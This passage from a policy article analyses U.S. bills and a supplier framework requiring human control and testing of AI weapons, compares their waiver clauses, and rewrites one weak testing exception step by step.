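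Representative Tom Barrett's amendment to the House defence bill, filed with the House Rules Committee in June, shares the weakness of covering only "offensive" lethal force. Its waiver is looser, because the secretary could lift the ban, without test results or a time limit, by finding that an "imminent threat" to national security requires it. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a separate bill on which Barrett joined two Democrats in July. It would exempt missile defence and otherwise require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses of AI weapons. Because of the "or", a supervisor who approves nothing would be enough. For five years commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, though an outdated database like the ones behind the Minab strike might count as one.

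### A bill without one

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), a bill from U.S. Senator Adam Schiff, would write the senior review of autonomous weapons into law with no waiver. A named commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over force, and a drone that lost its radio link could not choose new targets. The bill refers to the Pentagon's AI ethics principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so later revisions to those principles could not loosen the bill's requirements.

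Section 10 lists exclusions instead of providing for a waiver. One covers defence against incoming missiles and shells when nobody has time to authorise each shot, provided that death or serious injury is not a foreseeable result. It applies to Michael's 90-second case without requiring a finding of urgency. The testing duties in section 6 still apply under every exclusion, because section 10 does not lift them.

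Other exclusions are badly drafted. Section 10 exempts all "unarmed platforms" from the bill's list of prohibited uses as well as its design rules. Under a literal reading, an unarmed drone could track people in the United States without breaching the bill's ban on such tracking, although the Constitution would still apply. The missile-defence exclusion ends with "unmanned aircraft systems", which presumably refers to defence against drones but could be read as exempting drones themselves.

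The bill's reporting requirements also create an implicit exception. If the secretary cannot attest that a weapon complies, the Pentagon must "immediately cease all use" of it. Yet the accompanying report must include any operational justification "for continued use", and later reports to Congress, every six months, must justify the continued fielding of weapons that do not comply. A secretary could treat that justification as a waiver with no defined trigger or maximum length. An explicit waiver with conditions would be safer.

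| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Notice to Congress | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4113 | "Extraordinary circumstances", and errors no likelier than with trained people | Secretary, in person | One year, renewable | 5 days | In committee |
| Barrett amendment | "Imminent threat" | Secretary | None | 5 days | Filed in June |
| S. 4697 | An operational or national security justification | Secretary | A repair timeline, with no maximum | With the first review, then every six months | In committee |
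| House defence bill, section 1513 | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | Every six months until the end of 2032 | Passed by the House, in negotiation |

### The two defence bills

The last row comes from the May text of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Section 1513 would give the Pentagon a year to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies. Its best feature is its scope, which includes software that supports or materially influences decisions about force, such as target development. That would bring programs like Maven under the rules. But the section also provides for "conditional or temporary operational use" of systems and calls only for "appropriate and operationally responsive" safeguards in those cases. The Pentagon would decide what triggers such use, which official approves it and how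 long it can last.

The committee wrote a more exact exception elsewhere in the same text. The secretary can waive a limit on quantum computers that the Pentagon has not validated, but only case by case and for a specific machine, and must send Congress a written justification within 15 days.

Section 1512 would make Hegseth's 30-day target for new AI models a statutory objective. The framework must comply with testing requirements under "applicable law, policy, and guidance", so its limit comes from other rules, and the Barrier Removal Board could still waive any that are based only on policy.

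The Senate committee's bill is firmer. It would codify the senior review, set testing criteria and ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to Arms Control Today. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes the committee's list, which includes "standards for human judgment" and a central repository of incidents. Neither account mentions a waiver. If the final law requires the review without allowing a waiver, the deputy secretary will lose the current power to skip it, because a directive cannot override a statute. If negotiators copy the directive's waiver, "urgent military need" will become law without a definition. In both cases, the Barrier Removal Board would lose its authority over the requirements Congress had put into law.

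Neither version is close to certain to become law. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), but the Senate has not debated its own since a procedural vote failed on 14 July. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise. All these bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate committee based its AI provisions, is in line to chair that committee. A lapse would therefore be more likely to delay the stricter text than to end it.

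### A framework for suppliers

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, by a researcher who left Google DeepMind, proposes that companies refuse to supply AI for systems that select and engage targets unless a person controls each engagement. The rule would also cover systems that propose targets too fast for a person to properly evaluate them, even if someone is nominally in charge. It would exempt automated defences against incoming munitions.

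A seven-member review body would examine sensitive contracts within ten working days, which could be extended once by ten more. It could not block a deal, and the chief executive could override it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would include the number of overrides. The company would have to give 30 days' notice and list any unresolved findings before changing the body's mandate. No major cloud provider has adopted anything comparable.

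This waiver has no trigger and relies entirely on embarrassment. That could work in a company whose researchers can leave for a rival. It would work less well if the body lacked the facts, and the framework depends on the customer to disclose its legal analysis of how it will use a system. The framework's author expected that the Pentagon "wouldn't want terms at all".

### Seven tools and what commanders say against them

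Michael's complaint that nobody can foresee every exception is a good argument against a *specific trigger* that lists events. The Second Protocol avoids the problem by setting two factual conditions that can apply to any building. An AI clause could require that the enemy has done something that makes the tested version fail and that no tested alternative would serve. If both were true, a commander could use the exception even if nobody had foreseen the problem.

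A commander under fire may be unable to reach *a senior official outside the operation*, but putting a new weapon or software update into service takes days, so a telephone call adds little delay. Drafters can settle in advance the decisions that must be made in seconds, as the directive does for supervised missile defence. The official's independence matters more than rank, as the sonar case showed. The Senate bill is inconsistent on independence. It would codify the senior review, but section 917 would also give a new robotic and autonomous systems command its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review, so the command that wants the weapons would help to judge them.

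*Expiry* worries commanders because a waiver might lapse in mid-battle and ground a drone that troops rely on. Drafters can prevent this by setting the expiry date after the full test is due to finish, because a system that has passed no longer needs the waiver. Repeated renewal is the greater danger. S. 4113 allows any number of one-year renewals, though the secretary must certify the facts again each time.

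*A minimum test that nobody can waive* has to be short, because people may die while a unit waits for protection. S. 4113's comparison with human operators can take many trials. If trained people misidentify 2 percent of targets, a weapon must get through 149 trials without an error before testers can be 95 percent confident that it is no worse, because 0.98 multiplied by itself 149 times is just under 0.05. Recorded images and simulation can supply many of those trials quickly, though they will not reproduce everything an enemy might do. The comparison also doesn't account for volume, since software that proposes far more targets than an analyst will make more mistakes at the same error rate.

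Months of combat are a poor substitute for *later testing*, because nobody reliably records the targets that the software missed or the civilians it nearly selected. A better objection to later testing is that testers are scarce. The Senate bill would give the Pentagon's operational test office new duties over autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. A clause that ends the waiver if full testing has not begun by a fixed date would give the officials who want the system a reason to find the testers.

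Officers fear that *notice to Congress* will lead to leaks and interference. Existing notices can include a classified annex, and notice given after an operation cannot delay it. The five-day period in S. 4113 leaves time to write a letter and still lets Congress object while the waiver matters.

A yearly total of waivers, released some months late and without names, would reveal little to an enemy, although a sudden jump might show that something new had entered service. The Pentagon should also publish how many weapons officials placed in an exempt class, since those need no waiver and would be missing from the total.

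### Rewriting one clause

The invented ministry's weak exception read: "In urgent cases the programme manager may field an update before testing is complete, with such safeguards as are practicable." Suppose that on a Monday the enemy starts to hide missile launchers under a new kind of netting, and the targeting model stops detecting them. The supplier delivers a fix on Wednesday. Under the weak exception the unit can use it that day, whereas with no exception it would have to wait 45 days for the full test.

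1. *Replace "in urgent cases" with "where enemy action has made the model in service unreliable".* The commander can no longer use the exception for a routine upgrade or a tight schedule. The netting still qualifies, and a reviewer can check whether it existed.
2. *Replace the programme manager with the deputy minister, or a duty official outside the programme whom the deputy has named.* This costs a telephone call, perhaps at night. The person who decides is no longer someone whose performance depends on delivering updates.
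3. *Require a two-day trial first.* The fix arrives on Friday instead of Wednesday, and launchers may escape in between. Testers show the model 300 recent images that include friendly vehicles, hospitals and civilian lorries. If it wrongly marks none of them as a target, they can be 95 percent confident that its rate of such errors on similar images is below about 1 percent.
4. *Replace "such safeguards as are practicable" with an independent check of each target by a second analyst.* At 120 proposals a day and three minutes each, this takes six hours of an analyst's time daily. The analyst looks at the picture before the model's answer, which guards against automation bias.
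5. *Start the full test on the day of fielding, and end the permission after 60 days without renewal.* The commander might lose the fix if it fails. The test takes 45 days, which leaves 15 to correct a fault, and nobody can use a string of waivers to avoid the test.
6. *Report the reasons to the parliamentary defence committee within five days, and publish a yearly count.* This costs the commander almost nothing, because the ministry writes the letter. The committee can see whether "enemy action" has become a habit.

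The clause now reads:

> If enemy action has made the model in service unreliable, the deputy minister may field one update before full testing is complete, provided the update has passed a two-day trial on friendly and civilian objects. The deputy minister may name a duty official outside the programme to make this decision instead. Full testing must begin on the day of fielding. Until testing is complete, a second analyst must independently identify each target. The permission ends after 60 days and is not renewable. The deputy minister must send the reasons to the parliamentary defence committee within five days and publish the number of permissions each year.

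In the netting case, all of this takes two days and some analyst hours. That would be too long for an attack expected within hours, but a ministry that feared one could ask its testers to prepare a shorter trial in advance. The ministry could still repeal the rule, because it wrote it. To prevent that, parliament would have to put the clause in a statute, as the Senate committee proposes to do with the American senior review.
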